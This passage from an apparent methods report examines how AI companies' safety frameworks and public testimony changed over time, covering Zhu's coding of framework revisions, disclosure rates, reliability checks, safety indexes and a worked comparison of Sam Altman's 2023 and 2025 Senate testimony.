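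Zhu checked that zero on Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline has 15 edits, of which six are editorial and nine produce five material changes. All five changes are visible in the redline, but Anthropic's changelog and version history on their own fully identify only three. A reader of the redline still has to work out which edits matter, and for two of the five changes Anthropic did not state anywhere whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A redline would also be much less useful for a rewrite as large as version 3.0, because it would mark most of the document.

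Longer explanations didn't reliably reveal more. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to 14,274 words but contained only three discrete items. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate tended to be lower when the company listed more items, with a rank correlation of −0.58, compared with −0.24 for the number of words. Neither is statistically significant, which with only eight revisions would require a correlation of about 0.74 in either direction. The correlation for items also shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of material changes. It seems plausible that listing changes makes them easier to find, but these data are only weak evidence of that.

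### Choosing the denominator

Zhu traced 306 material changes from older commitments across all twelve revisions, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This is the study's most striking evidence of softening, but it excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 230/(306 + 173), or 48%.

These percentages answer different questions, and the tracing makes a third possible:

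| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When companies changed an existing commitment, how often did they loosen it? | 230/306 | 75% |
| What share of all existing commitments did they loosen? | 230/536 | 43% |
| What share of all material changes, including additions, loosened a commitment? | 230/479 | 48% |

The 75% figure supports the claim that companies weaken commitments more often than they strengthen them, but not that they loosened three quarters of their commitments, because many did not materially change. For a claim about the overall balance of a revision, the denominator should also include additions. This can make a large difference, as with Meta, which loosened 11 commitments and strengthened 13 but added 57.

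The 48% figure is probably too favorable to the companies, because a new sentence counts as an added commitment even if it begins "We may consider". Zhu also warns that the figures for Naver, a South Korean company, overstate its additions, because the only public English text of its first framework is a summary page. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the loosened share is 93% (56/60) without additions and 65% (56/86) with them, a majority either way.

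The same check should be applied to the 54 mixed edits, which Zhu's rule counts as weakenings. Counting them all as strengthenings instead would lower the share of weakenings from 75% to about 58%, still a majority.

None of these percentages measures the importance of a change, whichever denominator is used. Abandoning a promise to pause training counts as one change, and so does reviewing a document every twelve months instead of every six. An analyst who claims that a framework became weaker overall has to argue that the loosened commitments mattered more than the new ones.

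### Are weakenings harder to find?

Zhu also found that companies disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. Under the strict definition, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if all the changes were independent, but they aren't, because one team writes the account of a whole revision. Comparing within revisions avoids that problem. Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent.

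Under the lenient definition, the difference almost disappears, with companies leaving out 61 of 187 weakenings entirely (33%) and 16 of 54 strengthenings (30%). They more often mentioned the subject without stating what had changed when the change was a weakening. Zhu thinks this fits theories in which organizations display their formal rules to outsiders but are quieter about what they loosen. Zhu doesn't infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be keen on the new measures.

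### How far to trust the coding

Zhu is the study's only author, and no other person coded the documents independently. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, after which Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 codes individually and spot-checked the rest. All the reliability checks also used Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounts for 165 of the 392 changes, so the study has a conflict of interest because a Claude model helped code its own developer's documents.

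To check the codes, Zhu ran the first pass three more times without showing the model the earlier codes. The runs agreed well with one another, but they applied "partly announced" far more widely than Zhu had. Zhu therefore re-examined all 249 commitments on which any run disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model then coded those 249 without seeing Zhu's decisions. They matched 93% of Zhu's codes for whether a change was material, 83% for its outcome and 75% for whether the company had announced it. Zhu reviewed the remaining disagreements and changed 37 rows.

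The two steps barely changed the strict rate (67% to 64%) or the share of changes that loosened a commitment (77% to 75%). But the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because about 80 changes moved from silent to partly announced. An apparent difference between narrative announcements and itemized changelogs also faded. The 30% figure therefore depends heavily on what counts as mentioning a change.

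Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu was excellent on whether a change was material (alpha of 0.94 and 1.00) and on its outcome (0.92 for both). Agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was much lower (0.59 and 0.60), below the 0.667 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were between announced and partly announced. Both the strict rate and the finding that weakenings are harder to find depend on that distinction. The second coders' own strict rates were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58% for the same sample, so the overall rate looks reliable to within several points. The sample is too small to test the gap between weakenings and strengthenings.

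There is little sign that Claude's reading of Anthropic's documents produced the main results. Anthropic's combined strict rate is 102/165, or 62%, and the other companies' is 150/227, or 66%. Without Anthropic, the share of traced changes that loosened a commitment is still 67%. These comparisons can't rule out errors that Claude models make on every company's documents, or errors in the codebook, which Zhu wrote. Zhu has released the passages, codes and instructions, so others could add the missing human labels. Until they do, the finding that companies loosen existing commitments more often than they strengthen them is better supported than the finding that they hide the loosening.

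### The threshold that lost its number

Comparing versions of Google DeepMind's framework reveals a change that a dictionary count would miss. In version 2.0, a model would cross the threshold for speeding up AI research if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, from September 2025, the model must have "been used" that way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither version of the sentence contains the word "safety" or "risk", so a dictionary count would be zero for both.

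Zhu codes the edit as a weakening because the threshold lost its quantitative anchor. But under Zhu's own rule, the "2x" was only an illustration, since "e.g." introduced it. The other changes are stronger reasons to code the edit as a weakening. Without the fixed dates, "historical rates" could include the latest and fastest years, so a given pace of progress might no longer count as an acceleration. By dropping "can", DeepMind also narrowed the threshold from models that could have this effect to models that already have had it. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, and Zhu codes the edit as partly announced.

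Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, picked out the same edit. They scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere was lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. (Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.)

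Such scores are more useful for comparing companies than for tracking edits. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which the company has since replaced. The researchers also scored each criterion on a seven-level scale, so a company could weaken a sentence without changing its score. To track edits, they compared versions of the xAI and DeepMind frameworks by hand and recorded which criteria each edit affected. Replacing the "2x" threshold lowered DeepMind's scores for defining its thresholds and its risk tolerance.

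Stelling and colleagues note that a company making such edits may be strengthening its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes, or may have learned that its original commitment was badly designed. DeepMind might still use a precise figure internally, or might have decided that 2020–2024 was a poor baseline. Readers can't tell from the public text whether either explanation is right or the company decided to tolerate more risk. But even if DeepMind's practice stayed the same, its published commitment softened, because outsiders lost a standard they could have held the company to.

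The researchers argue that companies should publish changelogs with reasons, and cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as evidence that this is feasible. Zhu's results suggest that giving reasons isn't enough, since Anthropic explained its central decision in detail but didn't mention 27 material changes. California's law requires large developers to justify a material modification within 30 days, and the European Union's code of practice requires a changelog that states how and why a framework changed. Zhu points out that a general summary could satisfy both, and proposes that companies also list every material change and its direction.

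### Watching for unannounced edits

Zhu's rate covers formal frameworks, but companies also make promises on ordinary web pages, which they can edit without issuing a new version. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, on a site called Watchtower. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its transparency page several voluntary commitments made with the Biden administration in 2023. They included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honor the commitments. If it has done so, the deletion changed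 the text without changing the practice, which is the possibility that Stelling and colleagues describe.

Monitoring of this kind finds edits that nobody would otherwise know to look for, but a list of notable edits can't show how common such edits are. Measuring that requires a defined set of documents and a count of the changes that companies did disclose. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) is a preliminary attempt to classify how internet platforms notify users of policy changes. It also considers whether the notice came in time, which Zhu's measure does not cover.

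Formal frameworks can change without notice too. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file but kept the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. The two material ones were in Meta's framework, which the company replaced in March 2025 while still calling it version 1.1. One deleted the words "match or", so two people could quote version 1.1 accurately and still disagree about whether it applies to a model that equals the best existing ones.

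## Testing whether wording tracks commitments and conduct

Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks shows how companies changed their written promises, but not whether counting safety words would have detected those changes or whether the companies then behaved differently.

### Safety words against commitments

Safety words can become more or less common while commitments become stronger or weaker, which gives four combinations. The table lists the closest documented case of each.

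| | Commitments stronger | Commitments weaker |
|---|---|---|
| More safety words | No clear case; Meta's 2026 framework comes closest | Anthropic and OpenAI on pausing, 2026 |
| Fewer safety words | Partial case: OpenAI and Google, 2025 | Anthropic's transparency page, March 2025 |

In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, within days of each other. Both would pause or slow down only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Anthropic had already made its own pause pledge depend on what its rivals did, and the institute's reviewers thought OpenAI had weakened its pledge too. A search for "pause" would find the new endorsements but would not show that the companies' own pledges had become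 weaker.

Anthropic's transparency page lost safety language and published pledges together in March 2025, although the company said it still meant to honor them.

That same month, OpenAI and Google hardly used the word "safety" in their submissions to the White House, and later in the year both agreed to sign the European Union's code of practice. The case is only partial because nobody has shown that they used the word more in earlier, comparable documents.

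Meta could go in either column, depending on how the analyst judges a revision. Its 2026 framework is fuller than the previous one, and by Zhu's count Meta added or strengthened far more commitments than it loosened, so an analyst who counts commitments would put it in the left column. But the institute's reviewers concluded that Meta had backslid on pausing, and an analyst who gives most weight to the pause pledge would put it in the right column.

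None of these cases includes both a word rate and coded commitments from the same two documents. Counting safety words in the twelve revisions that Zhu traced would fill that gap with little work.

### Why counts and commitments come apart

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Calling for a worldwide pause is close to cheap talk, at least while few people expect every rival to agree. A company that promised to pause alone, however, could lose its lead.

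Legal review can also weaken a policy's commitments even as the amount of safety language grows. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes their thresholds and mitigations, which adds safety language. But the state might now enforce a firm promise, so a careful lawyer has a reason to prefer "may" to "will". This is an inference from incentives, but it fits the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 finding that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority.

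New products and incidents raise the count too. In April 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of how well its Mythos model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In June it published a statement about a government order suspending access to two models. Documents like these can add many words about risk without adding a promise. An analyst can test for this by removing documents tied to a release or an incident and checking whether the trend remains.

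Finally, the scope of a commitment can depend on one sentence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the pledges that the White House obtained in 2023. The July version covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best. Under the July wording, a company that stayed behind the leaders could have kept releasing models without the pledges ever applying. The edit changed the scope of all eight commitments but would hardly affect a count of safety words.

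Deleting a sentence has just as little effect on the count. Suppose a 10,000-word framework has 150 safety words, and the company deletes a 20-word promise to pause that contains one of them. The rate falls from 15.0 to 14.9 per 1,000 words.

### Responsibility without accountability

Some weaknesses in a text do not show up in particular words. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) closely read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven terms, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and started from the top 25 results for each company. Two researchers developed the codes together, and one then coded the full set.

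They distinguished responsibility, which companies presented as a shared duty to prevent harm, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify past harm. The companies spread responsibility across themselves, users, governments and civil society. Google wrote that companies and developers were "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", but it also wanted concrete guidance from governments and civil society, and its usage policy gave users duties too. The documents did not make clear who would face consequences if a model caused harm.

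A dictionary would miss this and might even score it as a strength. One Google document states an aim to "help shape responsible governance, accountability, and regulation". Many safety dictionaries would include two of those words, but the phrase doesn't make anybody accountable. In another document, Google used the word "safety" while urging governments to be cautious about legal liability.

The study is limited as evidence of softening because it covers documents collected by July 2025 without comparing earlier and later ones. Google's search engine also ranked the candidate documents for all three companies, including Google. De and colleagues approached the documents as expressions of corporate power. A more sympathetic reader could reply that it is reasonable to mention governments and users because they affect whether people use AI safely. Still, the distinction is easy to add to a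 codebook. For each commitment, the coder can record who must act if it fails and what they must do, and write "unstated" where the text is unclear.

### Validating a measure against conduct

Careful coding can establish what a company promised, but the analyst needs evidence from outside the text to find out whether the wording predicts what the company does.

The analyst chooses which conduct to measure before looking at any text scores. It should be something that a company could fail to do and that outsiders could observe either way, which rules out "takes safety seriously." "Completed external testing before broad internal use" might work, because the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI disclosed finishing external tests only after some period of such use. Other candidates are whether a company published a safety evaluation by a model's release date and whether it opposed a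 particular bill.

Next, the analyst dates each event. If a company loosens its testing promise in March and skips a test in June, the wording may have predicted the conduct. If it had already skipped the test in January, the March edit may only have updated the text to match what the company was already doing. A company may also decide to stop a practice months before it edits the document, so the publication date may not show when the decision was made.

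The people who score a company's conduct shouldn't see its text scores. Otherwise, someone who knows that the company changed "will" to "may" could read an ambiguous event as a broken promise. Removing company names also helps, although an expert will often recognize the company from the details.

Then the analyst tests whether adding the text score improves a simple forecast, such as that each company will do what it did last year. Suppose the simple forecast is right about 15 of 20 events. If adding the score raises that to 16, the wording adds very little to the forecast, even if it correlates with conduct on its own.

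### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the conduct of the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A "yes" required documentation that the company itself had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

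This agreement is weaker than it looks, though the researchers call it substantial. If both scorers answered "yes" about 52% of the time, the average in the final scores, they would agree on half the cases by chance. Cohen's kappa would then be about 0.51, below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from commitments that could mean many things, such as "empowering trust and safety teams". The team also refined its criteria while scoring, whereas a validation study should set them before scoring begins.

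The average score was 52.3%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied at the top with 83.3%, followed by Google with 80.0%. Apple, which joined about a year after the first signatories, had the lowest score, 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. (The paper gives their average as 74.4%, but the scores it lists average 77.2%.)

Results varied even more by commitment. Companies averaged 16.7% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many got those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The seven that made such models averaged 83.9%.

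A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public proof, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company could have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A "yes" is also limited evidence, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step regardless of contrary conduct. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

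These scores would be a poor outcome measure for validating a word count. A company that publishes more about safety gives the scorers more evidence and also uses more of the counted words, so the two measures would probably correlate even if the company's conduct were no better.

The scores would be more useful as a baseline. Anthropic tied for the top score on evidence from before it deleted some of the same commitments from its website. Someone could apply the rubric again to evidence from after March 2025. If Anthropic scored much lower while the other leaders scored about the same as before, that would suggest its disclosed conduct had changed along with the page.

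### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute used expert judgment instead of a yes-or-no rubric for its *AI Safety Index*. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains and came mostly from public sources, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade for each domain they were assigned, and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades. The grading wasn't blind, because the evidence sheets named the companies. The institute also had to assume that official company reports were truthful.

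Anthropic came first with a C+. The finding most relevant to softening is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. None of the 37 indicators measures change between versions of a commitment, and the index has no written rule for what counts as weakening. The finding rests on reviewers' comments, which describe rather different changes:

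- Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on its competitors.
- OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. It must acknowledge the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the others'.
- Google DeepMind "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, in the reviewers' judgment.
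- Meta "backslid" on its pause commitments, which the summary doesn't explain further.

All four changes would count as loosened commitments. But OpenAI kept several conditions on its new freedom, while a voided pledge has no force, so an analyst should code these two kinds of change separately.

The grades themselves are a bad measure of softening because they also reflect everything else the reviewers considered. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth even though the reviewers thought it had weakened its pledge. Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition.

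Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalizes models with public weights, since the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the pause pledges, because anyone can read the old and new frameworks, and Zhu's tracing confirms the change at Anthropic.

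The Future of Life Institute also concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The press release for the previous edition made a similar point in its title, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The 2026 conclusion draws on a gap between what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how their companies behave commercially and politically. For example, reviewers criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a month. This gap is evidence against taking executives' public statements at face value, but it doesn't show whether firmly worded safety frameworks predict safer conduct than vague ones.

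### How little nine companies can show

The index's grades allow a rough version of that test. One domain covers companies' written safety frameworks, and another, "Current Harms", covers benchmark results, safeguards, incidents and military use. When the letter grades are converted to numbers on the institute's scale, the correlation between the two domains is 0.70 across the nine companies, so companies with better frameworks seem to have better records.

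But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to very strong. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, and a good general impression of Anthropic could have raised both of its grades. Even a real correlation wouldn't show that the framework caused the better record, since a company with more money and staff can improve both.

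With nine companies, a correlation must reach about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With the seven companies whose revisions Zhu could compare, it must reach 0.75. Treating their 19 pairs of versions as independent would lower the threshold to 0.46, but one company's revisions usually share authors, lawyers and competitive pressures. Testing several text measures also raises the risk of at least one false positive, to about 40% with ten unrelated measures.

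A small sample can provide stronger evidence if the analyst makes a precise prediction in advance. Suppose the analyst names the three of nine companies most likely to miss a testing deadline, and exactly those three miss it. There are 84 ways to choose three companies from nine, so a random guess would be right only 1.2% of the time. A vaguer prediction, for example that companies with softer language will "perform worse", could fit many results.

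### Two tests from corporate reporting

Finance researchers have run this kind of test on thousands of documents. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk*, studied 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World, a stock index of large firms in developed countries. They used a language model adapted to climate text to find climate commitments and sort them into specific and non-specific ones. Their measure of cheap talk was:

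cheap-talk index = non-specific commitments / all commitments

A higher index helped predict faster growth in a company's emissions and more negative news coverage. The emissions result is much stronger evidence than a match between two text measures, because emissions come from the company's operations.

An analyst could calculate the same index for AI safety frameworks by treating a commitment as specific if it states an action, a trigger and an actor. However, the index can rise even when a company keeps all its specific commitments. For example, a framework with 30 specific commitments and 10 vague ones has an index of 10/40, or 0.25. Adding 20 vague commitments would double the index to 30/60, or 0.50. The analyst should therefore report the number of specific commitments beside the index. AI safety also has no measure like emissions that outsiders can compare across companies every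 year.

The second test, *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020), compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier reports, using four measures of textual similarity. Buying shares in the companies that had changed their reports least and betting against those that had changed them most would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, after adjustment for standard risk factors. Changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies. Share prices hardly reacted when the reports came out, which suggests that investors had overlooked the edits.

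Companies tend to reuse last year's financial report, so changes often mean that something has happened. The same could be true of safety frameworks, because a company has to choose to edit a promise it could have left alone. But a similarity score measures only how much the text changed. In financial reports, large changes tended to be bad news, but a large change to a safety framework might be mostly new commitments, as with Meta's. The score is best used to pick out documents for closer reading. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen also had market prices for thousands of companies, so a study of a dozen AI developers is unlikely to produce a similar result.

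### When words constrain a company

A change in wording can matter even if conduct stays the same. Where SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois apply, changing "will" to "may" in a company's framework changes what the state can enforce.

Wording also affects what staff can do. The Future of Life Institute credited some companies with whistleblowing policies that cover violations of the safety framework, but an employee can report a violation only if the framework still contains the rule. Under version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed with a model, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the decision, instead of only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Deleting that requirement would remove a check on management. These protections may be weaker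 in practice, since reviewers found that several companies' whistleblowing records didn't match their policies.

The evidence that reputational pressure influences companies is weaker. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to create such pressure, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", pointing to the growing number of companies that answer it. But he has an interest in the survey's success, and xAI stopped answering in 2026 after answering earlier editions. Four companies also weakened their pause pledges despite the publicity. They might have weakened them further without it, but the available evidence can't settle that.

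Conduct is a poor test of promises that apply only in rare circumstances. A company that drops a pledge to pause at a dangerous threshold may behave the same for years if none of its models reaches the threshold. The change still matters during that time, because the company is no longer committed to pausing if a model does reach it. In such cases, the analyst can report the loosened text as a finding in its own right and name the event that would test the promise.

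## A worked comparison and how to report it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the US Senate on May 16, 2023, and again on May 8, 2025. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, reproduces the second hearing in full and describes a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and some other industry leaders. The two testimonies are a good worked example because they are short enough to check every count by hand.

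### The texts and the counting rule

Both times, Altman submitted a prepared text, gave a spoken opening statement and answered questions. The prepared texts are *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), counted here from the copy on OpenAI's website, and *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), from the Senate Commerce Committee. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the first hearing, also contains the 2023 statement, so anyone publishing these counts should check them against it. OpenAI's copy is dated June 22, 2023, when Altman sent written answers to senators' follow-up questions. A program that took the date from the web page would date the testimony five weeks late.

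The rule counts "safe", "safer", "safely" and "safety" as forms of "safe", and "risk" and "risks" as forms of "risk". It covers only the running text, excluding title blocks, headings, notes and proper names. Hyphenated compounds count as one word.

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Words (approximate) | 4,460 | 1,340 |
| Forms of "safe" | 38 | 1 |
| Per 1,000 words | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 6.0 to 11.7 | 0.02 to 4.2 |
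| Forms of "risk" | 10 | 1 |
| Per 1,000 words | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 1.1 to 4.1 | 0.02 to 4.2 |

The 38 hits in 2023 are 27 uses of "safety", six of "safe", four of "safer" and one of "safely". The rule leaves out four headings, a child-protection product called Safer, one "unsafe" and one "safeguards". Including all seven would raise the 2023 count to 45 and leave the 2025 count at 1. The 2025 hits for "safe" and "risk" are in neighboring sentences. Altman wrote that the potential of AGI "won't be realized unless it's safe", and that AGI would create "new risk areas".

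The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, like those used earlier for the March 2025 submissions. The intervals for "safe" don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. The evidence on "risk" is much weaker. If Altman had been equally likely to mention risk at any point in either text, the shorter text would still contain at most one of the 11 mentions about 24% of the time.

### Where the fall comes from

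Four sections of the 2023 text have "Safety" in their headings and describe how OpenAI tests, releases and monitors its models and how it protects children. These sections make up about a quarter of the words but contain 23 of the 38 hits. In 2025, Altman covered OpenAI's own safety practices mostly in one sentence about transparency and testing by simulated attack.

The 2023 text is also more than three times as long, so he had more room for detail. Three other comparisons show how much these differences matter. The figures are rates per 1,000 words, with 2023 first.

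| Comparison | "Safe" | "Risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Full prepared texts | 8.5 → 0.7 | 2.2 → 0.7 |
| 2023 text cut off at the length of the 2025 text | 6.7 → 0.7 | 0 → 0.7 |
| 2023 text without its four safety sections | 4.6 → 0.7 | 1.5 → 0.7 |
| Spoken opening statements | 8.8 → 0 | 5.9 → 0 |

"Safe" falls in every row. "Risk" falls in three rows and rises in the other, because the word doesn't appear in the first third of the 2023 text. An analyst who counted only "risk" and compared equal lengths of text could truthfully report that Altman mentioned risk more in 2025.

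The last row comes from about 680 spoken words in 2023 and 830 in 2025. At the second hearing, Altman departed from his script to talk about growing up with a computer in St. Louis, and used neither word. His spoken opening statement is therefore a poor guide to the text OpenAI had prepared.

### Coding the position on licensing

The stance scheme requires a stated proposition, which in this comparison is "The government should require a license or other approval before companies develop or release the most powerful AI models."

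| Text | What Altman wrote or said | Code |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, prepared | The government "should consider" licensing or registration above a threshold of capabilities | Support, tentative |
| May 2023, spoken opening | The government "might consider" licensing and testing above such a threshold | Support, tentative |
| June 2023, written answers | "We support the development of" registration, disclosure and licensing requirements for future, highly capable models | Support |
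| May 2025, prepared | Nothing on licensing or approval | No position |
| May 2025, spoken opening | Nothing on licensing or approval | No position |
| May 2025, spoken answer | A "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be "disastrous" | Oppose |

The prepared texts go from tentative support to no position. That is a real difference, since Altman dropped a request he had made two years earlier, but leaving it out doesn't mean he opposed it. He used the word "disastrous" only in an answer, so comparing it with the 2023 prepared text mixes two different kinds of statement.

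The wording of the question also affects how to code Altman's answer. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed" approval process. Someone could support licensing and still object to a heavy-handed version of it. Altman didn't draw that distinction, and he went on to say he was nervous about "standards being set too early", so "oppose" is a reasonable code. The coder should still record that "heavy-handed" was Cruz's description.

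In the summary above the transcript, Lima-Strong reported that Altman had called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. That is broader than the exchange, which was about government approval. A coder working from the summary would record opposition to mandatory testing, which Altman hadn't expressed. Shortly after that exchange, Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, and Altman replied, "No, I think some policy is good."

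In his next sentence, he told Schatz that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far. This may be the best evidence of a change of mind at either hearing because he describes the change himself, although it concerns regulation in general and not licensing.

A fair comparison also needs spoken answers from 2023. *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that Altman voiced support for a national AI regulator. In his prepared text, he asks for licensing but doesn't mention a new agency, so the claim that he proposed a licensing agency has to be based on what he said under questioning. The summary doesn't cover what the regulator would do or whether his support had conditions, so a coder should quote the exchange from the official record.

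The written answers in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023) should be categorized separately. Altman had five weeks to prepare them, and they contain his firmest support for licensing. He gave Senators Kennedy and Durbin the same answer word for word, so a program would count that support twice unless the analyst removed the duplicate.

Transcripts can also attribute words to the wrong speaker. In the 2025 transcript, an answer by Michael Intrator, head of the computing company CoreWeave, appears under Cruz's name.

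### Rival explanations

In 2023 the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by arguing that AI companies "ought to be required to test their systems". In 2025 Cruz opened by attacking European-style regulation. Altman broadly agreed with the chair both times, so comparing the two hearings can't show whether his testimony changed because his views did or because his audience did. Several other explanations are also possible, and each could be tested against another document.

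| Rival explanation | Difference between the hearings | Document that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing title | "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" in 2023; "Winning the AI Race" in 2025 | OpenAI testimony from a 2025 hearing about safety rules |
| Committee | A Judiciary subcommittee in 2023; the Commerce Committee in 2025 | OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's testimony at Cruz's first AI hearing, in 2016 |
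| Questions | Cruz's question already described approval as heavy-handed | Altman's written answers to any questions senators sent after the 2025 hearing |
| Length | About 4,460 words in 2023; 1,340 in 2025 | OpenAI's longer submission to the White House from March 2025 |
| Changed products | ChatGPT was six months old in 2023; more than 500 million people used it each week in 2025 | OpenAI's safety reports on GPT-4 and on a model from spring 2025 |

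The low rate of safety words in Altman's May 2025 testimony is probably not a result of its brevity. OpenAI's March 2025 submission is over four times as long, but uses "safe", "safety" and "safely" only six times, or about once per 1,000 words. The submission belongs to a different genre, though, and OpenAI wrote it for the same administration, so it doesn't show whether audience affects the rate.

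The product explanation is more plausible than it may look. In his 2023 answers, Altman said that OpenAI reported its safety work mainly in documents called system cards, and he enclosed the one for GPT-4. By 2025 the company may have seen less need to describe its testing to senators. If the system cards had become more detailed by then, the information would have moved there, but if they had become less detailed, the case that OpenAI was paying less attention to safety would be stronger.

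### Why one comparison can give 24 results

An analyst extending this comparison to all of OpenAI's policy statements could reasonably use any of three dictionaries: forms of "safe" alone, forms of "safe" and "risk", or a longer list that includes "misuse" and "national security testing". The analyst could also use any of the four baselines described earlier and end the series in May 2025 or September 2026.

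Combining each dictionary with each baseline and end date gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible results. If OpenAI's language hadn't changed and each result had an independent 5% chance of showing a significant change, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The actual figure would be lower because the 24 analyses share much of the same text, but it would still be well above 5%. Using a language model as the coder adds more choices, which is how the "LLM hacking" described earlier arises. With two models and three prompts, the 24 results become 144.

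The remedy is to report every analysis. Readers learn much more from a sentence such as "the rate fell in 21 of 24 analyses, and the three exceptions all used the longer dictionary" (an invented result) than from the largest fall alone. They can also see where to look for the cause of the disagreement, which here might be that national-security terms had replaced safety terms. Because the 21 analyses overlap heavily, they shouldn't count as 21 separate pieces of evidence.

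The set should include only reasonable specifications. Analysts should exclude a comparison of the 2023 prepared text with the 2025 spoken opening because it mixes genres, even though it would produce a large fall. Writing down the reason for each exclusion before counting makes it harder to discard an inconvenient result later.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies the same method where it should find no effect, for example to a list of ordinary words that are about as common as the safety words but have no particular connection to safety. If the frequency of these words falls as much as that of the safety words, the cause is probably a general change in the kind of document.

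Forms of "tool", "help" and "people" can serve as an illustration:

| | 2023 count | 2025 count | Rate per 1,000 words |
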